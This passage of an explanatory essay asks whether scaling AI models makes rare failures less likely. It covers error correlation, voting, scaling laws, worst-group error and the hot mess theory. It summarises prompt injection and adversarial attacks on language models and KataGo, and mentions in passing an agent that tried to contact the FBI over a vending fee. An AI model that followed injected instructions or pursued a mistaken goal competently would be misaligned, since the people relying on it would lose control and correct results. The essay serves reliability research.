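These results are only partly bad news for larger models, for at least two reasons. First, a very accurate model gets only the hardest questions wrong, and those probably include many with one especially tempting wrong answer and some with a mistaken answer key. Part of the extra agreement could come from this selection. Second, strong models make fewer errors. Suppose two weak models are each wrong on 30% of questions, both wrong on 15%, and give the same wrong answer on half of those. They share a wrong answer on 7.5%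 of all questions. If two strong models are each wrong on 8%, both wrong on 4%, and match on three-quarters of those, they share a wrong answer on only 3%. But as models have improved, they have become worse at catching each other's remaining errors. In this example, if one model checks the other, 25% of the first model's errors get past the second in the weak pair, compared with 37.5% in the strong pair.

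Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms ranking applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, and some firms will have drawn the same model. Even so, 20 opinions from language models provide much less redundancy than 20 independent ones.

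Giving models the same information can have a similar effect. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. The models answered each question first on their own and then with a report that a retrieval system had compiled from a curated body of radiology knowledge. Every model received the same report for a given question. The researchers measured each question's robustness, meaning the fraction of models that answered it correctly.

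The report raised average robustness from 0.74 to 0.81 and the proportion of questions in the highest band of robustness from 50% to 72%. Small models gained most. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, went from 51% to 71% correct, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 85% to 88%. But the proportion of questions in the lowest band also rose, from 9% to 11%. The models agreed more strongly with each other on 95 questions where the majority was right and on 11 where it was wrong.

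The rise from 9% to 11% amounts to only three or four questions, too few to conclude that shared reports cause more collapses. It is safer to conclude that the worst cases did not improve along with the rest. They also became harder to spot, because a doctor who polled all 34 models would probably find near-unanimous agreement reassuring, even though every model had read the same report.

### A million steps without an error

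The best recent evidence for redundancy comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got a language model to make every move correctly.

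They did this by using a new call to the model for each move. Each call received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned one move and the resulting position, and the program passed both to the next call. No call had to process a long history in which earlier confusion might have built up.

For each move, the program collected answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers are identical, the chance that the right one wins is

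1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Suppose a call is wrong once in a thousand times. With a margin of k = 1, the first answer wins, and the chance of finishing a million steps without an error is practically zero. With k = 2 it is about 35%, and with k = 3, which Meyerson and colleagues used, it is about 99.9%. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at the same error rate a trillion steps would need a margin of about five for a 95% chance of success.

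Each move took at least three calls, for a total of more than three million. The run would have cost far more if each call had made many moves. A call counts as a correct vote only if all its moves are right, and at 99% accuracy per move, the chance of getting 100 in a row right is only 37%. In the researchers' formula, the expected cost therefore grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

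Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not produce a long reasoning chain before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors per move, but they estimated that the more expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they never made a mistake. Asking GPT-4.1-mini three times was cheaper than asking a better model once. The reliability came from computation while answering and depended little on extra parameters.

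The formula assumes that errors are independent, and the researchers tried to make this roughly true. They discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because they suspected that both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The error rate rose to around 10% in answers longer than about 700 tokens. Discarding the flagged answers made only a modest difference to average accuracy, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such moves in the whole run, but there were many more when checking was loose.

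A preliminary test had found no sign of such a problem, but it was too small to reveal a handful of unusually difficult moves among a million. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move went wrong both times. At around one error per thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors.

One occurred in the full run, at step 10,241, and took 18 votes to settle. The right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. The model repeatedly tried to put disk 13 on another pile, treating disk 14 as the top of that pile when it was at the bottom. It sometimes listed disk 13 at one end of the new pile and sometimes at the other. Because the program required answers to match exactly, it counted these as two different candidates. This split the votes for the wrong move, which can only have helped the right one. The right answer pulled further ahead in extra samples, so it would probably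 have won anyway. But if the model had been more likely to choose the wrong move than the right one, more votes would have made the error more certain.

The puzzle suited the method unusually well. Each move has one right answer under the strategy, a short list describes the whole situation, and a program can easily check whether two answers match. The researchers also knew the correct moves, so they could measure the error rate beforehand. A system running the grocery from the earlier examples would have none of these advantages. For example, two sensible milk orders may differ by three cartons, and nobody can say for certain which is right.

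More importantly, the researchers supplied the strategy. If it had been wrong, every call would have received the same wrong instructions, and voting would have helped the models follow them accurately for a million steps to the wrong arrangement of disks. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (following it), and their main experiment tested only execution. In a smaller experiment, they also let models break a problem down and vote on the breakdown. This method solved all the multiplications of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six digits. That is promising, but multiplication, like the disk puzzle, has one right answer.

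They think the approach could make AI safer, because each call is given little information about the world, has a narrow task and can run on a small model. This is almost the opposite of the capacity argument, in which safety would come from one system that knows a great deal.

### Reliability amplification

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had proposed a more general version of this idea, called capability amplification, which combines many fast, weak agents into a slower, stronger one. Naive amplification reduces reliability. If ten weak agents each fail independently 1% of the time, and one failure ruins the result, the combination fails almost 10% of the time. Repeating the process for several rounds can make failure nearly certain.

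He therefore posed a companion problem, reliability amplification, in which the goal is to turn an AI that usually behaves well into one that is much less likely to fail. Voting is the natural candidate solution. In the example, replacing each of the ten agents with three that vote cuts the failure rate from almost 10% to about 0.3%, if the three fail independently.

Christiano treated inputs that make failure likely as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. If a particular request misleads an agent nearly every time, it will mislead three copies of that agent too. He suggested measuring progress on this problem by how hard bad inputs are to find, because an input that nobody can find in practice does no harm. He planned to alternate this kind of improvement with distillation, in which developers train a new, faster agent to imitate the improved one.

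However, distillation could bring the shared faults back. The new agent learns from the committee's decisions, including any mistake most members made, and the next committee consists of copies of that agent. The proposal explains what redundancy would have to achieve, but doesn't show that a trained model's failures are independent enough to achieve it.

### Is there redundancy inside one network?

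So far the voters have been separate programs, models or calls. The capacity argument needs something similar to happen inside a single large network.

Von Neumann considered the same question about the brain. He noticed that nerves are bundles of fibres, rather like the bundles in his multiplexed machine, but thought the brain probably worked on different principles. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch later recalled, in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, that von Neumann was unhappy with his result because it required better neurons than he could expect to find in a real brain.

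In von Neumann's machine, the copies all compute the same thing, and special organs restore the majority after each step. Nobody deliberately builds either feature into a language model, so its billions or trillions of weights don't amount to that many votes. Training could produce something similar, though. Engineers can often delete a fair proportion of a network's weights (called pruning) without much loss of average performance, which suggests some protection against scattered damage, such as the cosmic ray in Loosemore's example.

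A false conclusion that the network learned is more like a design mistake in software than a worn-out part. As with Loosemore's constraints, training may have put the same mistake into the parts that are supposed to outvote it. Pruning experiments can't settle this, because they remove parts of the network and measure ordinary performance. The capacity argument needs the sound parts to correct a mistake the network has learned.

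Redundancy is more plausible in what the network knows. For example, it may know many facts that could outweigh the grocery agent's mistake about milk. The findings about correlated errors cast some doubt on this, since models from different companies, with different weights, still converge on the same wrong answers. But the findings don't rule out this kind of redundancy, because they concern errors that survived whatever checking the models did.

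Even a network with perfect internal redundancy would have a weak point at its output. Von Neumann observed that a machine with a single output line can't be more reliable than the last component on that line. When a language model writes by sampling, that component is the random draw. In the refund example, the draw would sometimes produce a denial no matter how many parts of the network had computed the same scores. A larger network that produced those scores would be no safer. A later step might catch the mistake, or the operator could lower the temperature or take a vote over several complete answers.

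## Whether lower average error reaches the rare cases

A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters learned in training. Larger models might still learn fewer such mistakes. The second premise of the capacity argument relies on this, since it holds that a system that makes fewer errors on average also makes fewer in rare cases. Developers can forecast the average error fairly well before they train a model, but they can't tell much from the forecast about which errors will remain.

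### How average error falls with size

For language models, the average in question is usually prediction loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is 1 bit. If it gave 25%, the loss is 2 bits. A scaling law is a formula for how the average loss falls as the model, its training data or its training computation grows. For the number of parameters N, the formula is roughly

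L(N) ∝ N^(−α)

*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) gives α as about 0.076 for language models. At that value, each tenfold increase in parameters reduces the remaining loss by about 16%.

Suppose a failure rate followed a law of the same form, with exponent −a. Cutting the rate to a tenth would then require 10^(1/a) times the size. The exponents below are illustrative, not measured.

| Exponent | Failure rate after a tenfold increase in size | Increase in size needed for a tenth of the failures |
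|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 32% of the old rate | 100 times |
| −0.25 | 56% of the old rate | 10,000 times |
| −0.1 | 79% of the old rate | 10 billion times |

If size means training computation, and that keeps growing about fivefold a year, the three cases would take roughly 3, 6 and 14 years. So even if the premise is true, the improvement may come too slowly to help much. Developers also improve their methods and data, which could shorten these times, but a scaling law describes only the effect of size when the method is fixed.

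Putting 0.076 into the table would not show how slowly breakdowns will fall, because prediction loss averages over every token, including commas, while a breakdown may depend on a single token. For example, a decisive token, such as the one with which the grocery agent withdraws a recalled product, might come up once in a million tokens, and the model might give it a probability of one in a thousand. The loss on that token would be about 10 bits, but it would add only 0.00001 bits to the average. The average would therefore look the same whether the model learned to handle recalls perfectly or never learned to handle them.

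The failure rate can also fall much faster than loss. If there are two possible actions and the model's probability for the right one rises from 40% to 60%, the loss on that token falls by about 0.6 bits, but a system that always takes the more likely action goes from always wrong to always right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining scaling forecasts with stress tests and task-specific tests, because a model can improve steadily on average and still fail catastrophically in rare cases.

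### Why models learn rare cases last

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed about the simplest learner that produces a scaling law. It memorises the right answer for every item it sees and fails on any item it has not seen. If item i turns up with probability θ_i, the expected error after n examples is

E_n = Σ_i θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n

Each term is the chance that the item comes up now multiplied by the chance that it never came up before. For an item that occurs once in a million examples, the chance that the learner has not seen it is about 90% after 100,000 examples, 37% after a million, and less than 0.005% after ten million. Each rare case therefore goes from almost certainly unlearned to almost certainly learned over a fairly short range in the number of examples.

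But there are always rarer cases behind it. In many kinds of data, frequency follows Zipf's law, under which the frequency of an item is roughly a power of its rank. The second most common word in English text occurs about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. In the first 20,469 words of one book, Hutter found that more than half of the different words appeared only once. If frequency falls as rank to the power −(α + 1), the learner's error falls as

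n^(−α / (1 + α))

With α = 1, cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. With α = 0.1, where rare items make up far more of the total, it takes 100 billion times as much. After n examples, most of the remaining error comes from items with a frequency of about 1/n, which would be expected to appear about once in that data. The error falls much faster if the number of different items is finite and the data eventually covers them all.

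Hutter's model accounts for the amount of data but not the size of the learner. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea to parameters. They suppose that a network learns separate skills or pieces of knowledge, each of which it either has or lacks. Skills that are needed more often reduce the average loss more, so the network learns them first. If the frequencies of skills follow Zipf's law, a network that has learned the n most common skills will lack a skill it needs on a share of predictions that falls as n^(−α). If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, the loss of a network with N parameters falls as N^(−α), which is the observed law.

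The measured value of α in Pythia, a family of open language models, was 0.083. Taken literally, this means that a network that had learned the million most common skills would still lack the one it needed for about 30% of its predictions, or about 17% if it had learned a billion. Most of those predictions would be harmless, such as guessing a stranger's surname, but the calculation shows that skills that are each rarely needed can together account for a large share of predictions.

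The theory worked well on a problem that Michaud and colleagues designed for it. They gave small networks 500 tasks, whose frequencies followed a Zipf distribution. Each task was to say whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones added up to an odd number. Larger networks learned more of the tasks, roughly in order of frequency, and each task went quite suddenly from unlearned to learned. The average error over all 500 fell smoothly, so a developer watching only that average would not have seen the jumps.

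Real language models fit the theory less well. On most tokens, loss fell gradually across several model sizes, and the researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. When they grouped tokens by the skills that a small model seemed to use, group size fell with rank to the power −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty in the exponent was at least 0.2, so the result only weakly confirms the theory.

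Later theory has partly supported the link with Zipf's law. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives the same relation between data and loss as Hutter, and its simulations match. But *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) finds this relation only for classification. In that paper's artificial languages, which build large features out of smaller ones, giving the features a Zipf distribution did not change how fast next-token prediction improved in the long run. So rare skills may not explain the scaling laws of language models, even if models do learn those skills late.

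### What the remainder contains

In these theories, growing models learn cases from most to least frequent, so the premise is right about any rare case in the training data, provided that the model grows enough. But the remaining failures are the ones testers are least likely to find, and how often something appears in the training text has little to do with how much a failure on it matters. For example, the training text may contain far more recipes than product recalls, even though an error about a recall could be more serious.

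*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) treats how common a feature is and how important it is for prediction as separate quantities. Going from the most common features to the rarest, frequency falls with an exponent ζ and importance with an exponent β, and the loss falls as data to the power −(β − 1)/ζ. If both exponents are 2, the power is −0.5, as in Hutter's model. If ζ stays at 2 but β is only 1.2, so that rare features matter more, the power is −0.1. One could do the same calculation with harm in place of importance for prediction, and if rare situations tend to be the dangerous ones, expected harm would fall more slowly than the number of errors.

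Hutter's model is too pessimistic in one way, because its learner can't generalise. A language model that has never read about a recall of infant formula may know about recalls of other food and about what contamination does to babies. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) gives another reason for some optimism. In its simplified model, some inputs are inherently much harder than others, and the chance that k attempts at an input all fail falls as a power of k. Training on more data makes that chance fall more steeply, so repeated attempts help more, up to a limit that depends on how hard the hardest inputs are. Simulations and two tests based on real data, one on image labels and one on mathematics problems, agreed with the theory.

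The theories leave out several other kinds of failure. In Michaud's model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, so it never learns a false rule. The model also leaves out networks that learn a bad goal well and opponents who search for the skills a network lacks. The order in which a network learns skills doesn't explain why models sometimes fail on easy questions either. False rules are the best studied of these failures, because a rule that works for the majority can reduce average error while increasing the error on a minority.

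### Worst-served groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Few of the blond people in the training set were men, so gender was a useful but misleading clue. The researchers divided the photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender, and recorded the highest error among the groups. They gave all four groups the same total weight in training so that the small ones would not be neglected.

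Widening the network lowered the average error but raised the error on the worst group from 25.6% to more than 60%. The result was similar on a second task, telling land birds from water birds, where the misleading clue was the background. A fairly small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

Their explanation is that a small network couldn't memorise the exceptions. Because the few blond men were weighted heavily in training, a rule based on gender would have produced a large training error, so the network had to learn to recognise hair colour. A large network could use gender for most people and memorise the blond men one by one. It then made no errors in training, but memorising those faces didn't help it classify new ones. In simulated data, the harm disappeared when the researchers removed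 the misleading clue or made the groups equal in size, and larger models then did better on the worst group too.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They tested several kinds of network on image and language tasks and found that greater size never clearly hurt performance on the worst group. Among pretrained networks (those already trained on other data), the larger ones did steadily better on the birds and on a test of whether one sentence contradicts another. On the birds, replacing an 18-layer network with a 152-layer one cut the worst-group error by about 18%. Size made little difference on the celebrity photographs, or for networks trained from scratch.

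The two studies differed in at least three ways:

- **Training objective.** Sagawa and colleagues gave the small groups extra weight, while Pham and colleagues minimised the ordinary average, as a developer who doesn't know the groups would have to.
- **Pretraining.** The improvements that Pham and colleagues found were all in pretrained networks.
- **The meaning of size.** Pham and colleagues made whole networks deeper or wider. In the bird experiment, Sagawa and colleagues kept one pretrained network fixed and added more random combinations of its outputs.

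The difference in objective probably matters most. Sagawa and colleagues also tried ordinary training and found that the worst group did badly at every size. The extra weight helped that group in small networks, but large networks lost this benefit, which ordinary training never provided. Both results can therefore be right, and neither shows that size alone protects a minority.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that larger pretrained models generally did better on the worst group, but only when the researchers also balanced the classes, such as blond and non-blond people, using a method that suited the dataset. Discarding surplus photographs from the larger class helped on the celebrity dataset but hurt on the bird dataset, because it removed many of the few pictures of land birds over water. Showing the smaller class more often made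 the worst group's accuracy collapse during long training.

The largest of these studies gives less reason to think that adding parameters helps. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images with text, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. They used ImageNet (a general test of image recognition), the celebrity photographs, and artificial pictures of cars with two misleading clues, such as a city street and a traffic light around a country car. The correlations below run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation in rank.

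| | ImageNet, average accuracy | Celebrities, worst group | Cars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger model, all else equal | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

The last row comes from 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them. On the cars, it did better in 12 and worse in 13, so the average drop of 4.2 points reflects wide variation more than consistent harm. Three models with ImageNet accuracy between 83% and 85% got 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on the worst group of cars, differences that someone comparing their average accuracy could hardly have predicted.

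Data helped more than parameters did. Models trained on a filtered set of about 2 billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group of cars, while those trained on an unfiltered set of 2.5 billion averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to filtering alone, which may be too strong, since the two sets of models could differ in other ways. Still, the results suggest that scaling up protects minority groups more when it adds more and better examples than when it adds parameters.

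All this evidence comes from classifying images or short texts, and the groups are common enough to test directly. A reasoning failure that happens once in a million conversations may behave differently. But if average accuracy is a poor guide to performance on a group that researchers can name and count, it is hard to be confident that it is a good guide to cases nobody has thought of.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

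Larger models can also do worse than smaller ones on individual questions. A model's answer to a single question depends partly on chance, so Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, pretrained ten copies of a model from different random starting points and fine-tuned each copy on the task five separate times. After accounting for this randomness, they still found questions on which the larger models were worse.

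The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on its results, describes several. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on eleven of the prize tasks and found that on six of them, performance fell as models grew but then recovered. Adding a single worked example to the instructions made the trend flat or U-shaped on all eleven.

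A decline in performance over a few model sizes is therefore weak evidence about much larger models, and so is an improvement. On a prompt injection task, in which the text a model is supposed to process contains its own instructions, performance first improved with size and then got worse. The prize paper singled out this task as one where performance was likely to keep getting worse, plausibly because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following the wrong ones. These models are now several generations old, so the results are useful mainly as a warning against extrapolating a trend in either direction.

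### Why smooth fitting needs many parameters

Prompt injections differ from the photographs of blond men because somebody may write them on purpose. An adversarial input is one that a person or program has chosen in order to make a model fail, often by slightly changing an ordinary input. Such inputs can be extremely rare in normal use, but an attacker can supply them at any time.

A mathematical result gives some reason to think that size helps here. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model with p parameters that learns from n examples, each consisting of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The labels contain some random noise. If the model fits the labels so closely that it must have fitted part of the noise, then, leaving out constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least

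√(nd / p)

The Lipschitz constant is the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A model with a low constant is smooth, so a tiny change to a picture can't change the model's answer much.

The proof compares the number of functions a model can represent with the chance that any one of them fits the noise in the labels. Under an assumption about the inputs called isoperimetry, a smooth function of many variables takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. A given function with Lipschitz constant L is therefore very unlikely to fit the noise, with a probability of roughly exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) functions that differ enough to matter. For one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula.

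For a million pictures of 1,000 numbers each, a million parameters may be enough to fit the labels, but the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of at least about 32. Lowering it to 1 would take about a billion parameters. These figures are only illustrative because the formula leaves out large constants. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the bound with a factor of ε/512, where ε measures how far the model fits into the noise, so the guaranteed minimum is far lower. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to inputs that violate the isoperimetry assumption.

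The theorem shows that a smooth model must be large to fit noisy data this closely, but not that training a large model will produce a smooth one. Smoothness also guarantees only that a model responds similarly to similar inputs. If the grocery agent is smooth and treats one recall notice as an obstacle to keeping the shelves full, it will treat slightly reworded notices the same way.

### Whether larger language models resist attack

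FAR AI, a safety research organisation in Berkeley, tested this directly. Its first paper on the question, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), reported that larger models tended to resist attacks better, but that the effect was weak. Chance differences in training could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes that of a tenfold increase. The researchers found no simple formula linking size to the success of attacks, even after training the models to resist them, although such formulas work well for prediction loss.

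*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024; latest version 2025) extended the work. The researchers tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters and newer Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as whether an email is spam, and the attacks added a short piece of text to the input. The researchers counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that errors it would have made anyway didn't count as successful attacks.

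Without special training, the results varied by task. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference, even though the largest model was much more accurate than the smallest on ordinary inputs.

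Adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and then train it on the attacked inputs with the right answers, protected models against attacks much more effectively than increasing their size. On several tasks, it cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computation to reach the same level of robustness. They also resisted a slightly different kind of attack better than smaller models did, but no model of any size reliably resisted a very different kind.

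Howe and colleagues found that, at every model size they studied, attacks became more successful when the attacker and defender both doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and they think defenders of sufficiently large models could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. This is the best argument for the premise in this area. It depends on the trend holding well beyond the sizes they tested, and on developers training models against attacks as well as making them larger.

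### Go programs with an exploitable weakness

Language models still make plenty of ordinary mistakes, but making them much better overall may not eliminate rare catastrophic failures. KataGo, a leading program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human, yet it has a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program discovered that KataGo mishandles certain large groups of stones that form a ring, letting the opponent surround and capture them. One of the researchers, a strong human player, learned the method and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

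KataGo chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, and each step of the search is called a visit. More visits take more computation and normally make the program stronger. The attack still worked when KataGo used as many as ten million visits per move.

The theory of rare skills suggests a possible reason. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that when similar programs play two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago, the positions that arise follow Zipf's law. If Go is similar, a program that learns by playing against itself gets a lot of practice at common positions and very little at strange ones. Its average strength can keep rising because good opponents rarely create the strange ones. But an opponent who knows about the ring can create it in game after game, and the program's average strength no longer describes how well it plays in those games.

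KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers adapted an earlier attacking program to play against the May 2024 version, and it won 56% of its games with a larger, more oblong ring when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. The training still helped, since the original attack had won more often against the undefended program, and the researchers think the training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. More search also reduced the attackers' win rates, by amounts that varied between attackers. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that elsewhere, extra computation can make answers to easy questions worse.

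## Whether larger models fail at random or consistently

KataGo can lose to the same trick repeatedly, while the model that tried to contact the FBI over a vending machine's daily fee ran the machine carefully on another attempt. The third premise of the capacity argument is that breakdowns are failures of competence rather than competent pursuit of a wrong goal. One way to test this is to give a model the same task many times. A confused system might fail differently each time, while a system with a wrong goal might keep reaching the same wrong result.

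### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose a grocery should order 20 cartons of milk. One agent always orders 26, while another orders 14 half the time and 26 the other half. Both are always off by 6 cartons, so both have an average squared error of 36. The first agent's error is all bias because its orders average 6 cartons too many, while the second's is all variance because its orders average the correct 20.

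In general, if y is the right answer, f is the model's answer on one attempt and f̄ is its average answer over many attempts, then

average of (f − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (f − f̄)²

or, in words, error = bias² + variance. Error-incoherence is the fraction of the error that is variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The ratio of variance to error is 0 for the agent that always orders 26 and 1 for the agent that alternates. For a set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

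The figures below are invented.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Large model | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

The large model makes 60% fewer random errors and 90% fewer consistent errors than the small model, so random errors make up twice as large a share of its total. A buyer who knew only that share might choose the small model, even though its total error is five times as high.

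If a model passes a pass/fail test with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), which add up to its failure rate, 1 − p. Dividing the variance by the failure rate gives an error-incoherence of p. Over a set of equally weighted tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a model would pass a test it has just failed if it took the test again. Of the two systems that each score 90%, the steady one, which fails the same questions every time, has an error-incoherence of 0, and the erratic one has 0.9.

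### The hot mess theory

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to test the "hot mess theory", which co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher, put forward in a 2023 essay. He suggested that greater intelligence tends to make behaviour *less* coherent. People are the most intelligent creatures known, and they change their minds, undermine their own plans and want incompatible things. Yet he noticed that many fears about very intelligent AI assume it will pursue one goal single-mindedly.

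His evidence was a small survey. Four people listed AI models, other organisms, well-known humans and human institutions, with 60 entries in all. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He did not tell any of them his hypothesis. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, both among living creatures and among AI models and institutions.

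Sohl-Dickstein treated this as a pilot study. The raters were few, knew him personally and had similar scientific backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because his question combined several ideas: whether a single fixed goal explains the entity's behaviour, whether its goals are consistent, and whether it undermines itself. A large company with many aims might score badly on the first and well on the others. He also acknowledged that a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of the crow's actions.

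A less coherent system doesn't necessarily have less effect on the world. If a system has ten times the capability of another but consistently applies half as large a share of it, it still applies five times as much capability toward its aims. We also can't confirm anything from the survey's rankings about how an AI model's errors vary, because nobody in the survey observed a model repeating a task.

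### What the experiments measured

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which has up to 32 billion parameters. All of them date from 2025 and have since had several successors. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent tries to fix a reported fault and automatic tests check its work
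- questions about AI safety, such as how the model would feel about being switched off

The researchers collected at least 30 answers to every question. On the science and general-knowledge tests, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the instructions and collected three answers with each set, so part of the variance comes from changes in the instructions. They asked the Anthropic and OpenAI models to give a probability for each option, so that an unsure model could spread probability across the options instead of picking one at random. For these questions they used a version of the decomposition suited to probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

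The calculation assumes that every answer key is right. If a key is wrong, a good model will disagree with it every time, and the disagreement will count as bias.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The most regular result was that error-incoherence rose with length. When the researchers grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. It was also higher for software repairs that took more actions. Among the Qwen3 models, it rose with reasoning length in almost the same way at every size, even though the larger models were more accurate.

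Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question, to allow for the most obvious explanation, that models reason longer about harder questions. They split each question's answers at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence on both GPQA and the software repairs, while average accuracy was similar in the two halves.

This comparison holds the question fixed, but not what happened during each attempt. A model that starts badly may go on longer because it is stuck, in which case the trouble causes the length. Critics also suggested that a short argument may make only one answer to a question plausible, while a long argument may make several plausible. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was used.

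Another experiment in the paper tested the effect of length more directly by raising the models' reasoning budgets. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning made errors random, one would expect error-incoherence to rise with the budget. An unusually long attempt therefore seems to be a sign of an unreliable answer rather than the cause, and an operator could use it as a warning even without knowing what the cause is.

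### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, a rough measure of difficulty. Performance improved with model size in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easiest questions but rose somewhat on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Squared bias fell at about the same rate in every group, while variance fell quickly on easy questions and slowly on hard ones. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar rise in error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 family did not.

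Size had a clearer effect in an artificial experiment. The researchers wrote a simple program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical valley by taking short steps downhill, and trained small networks to imitate it. The height of the valley at a point x is

½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

where b is the lowest point and A sets how steep the sides are in each direction. The point x has four coordinates, and the steepest direction is 50 times as curved as the shallowest. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned from 20,000 downhill paths. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias was the distance from the lowest point to the average finishing point, and variance was the scatter of the finishing points.

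As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. If AI agents developed the same way, a capable agent would be more likely to make mistakes while pursuing a good goal than to pursue a bad goal competently.

That conclusion depends on what counts as variance here. The networks always took their most probable step, so a network starting twice from the same place would finish in the same place. The scatter comes from the different starting points, which the researchers chose around the lowest point. If a network always stopped a little short of the lowest point, its finishing points would form a ring around it and their average would be close to it, so this regular mistake would count almost entirely as variance. The training data also contained only the correct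 goal. The experiment shows that accurate aim and steady execution can improve at different rates, but it doesn't show which improves more slowly in a language model that has learned from human text and rewards.

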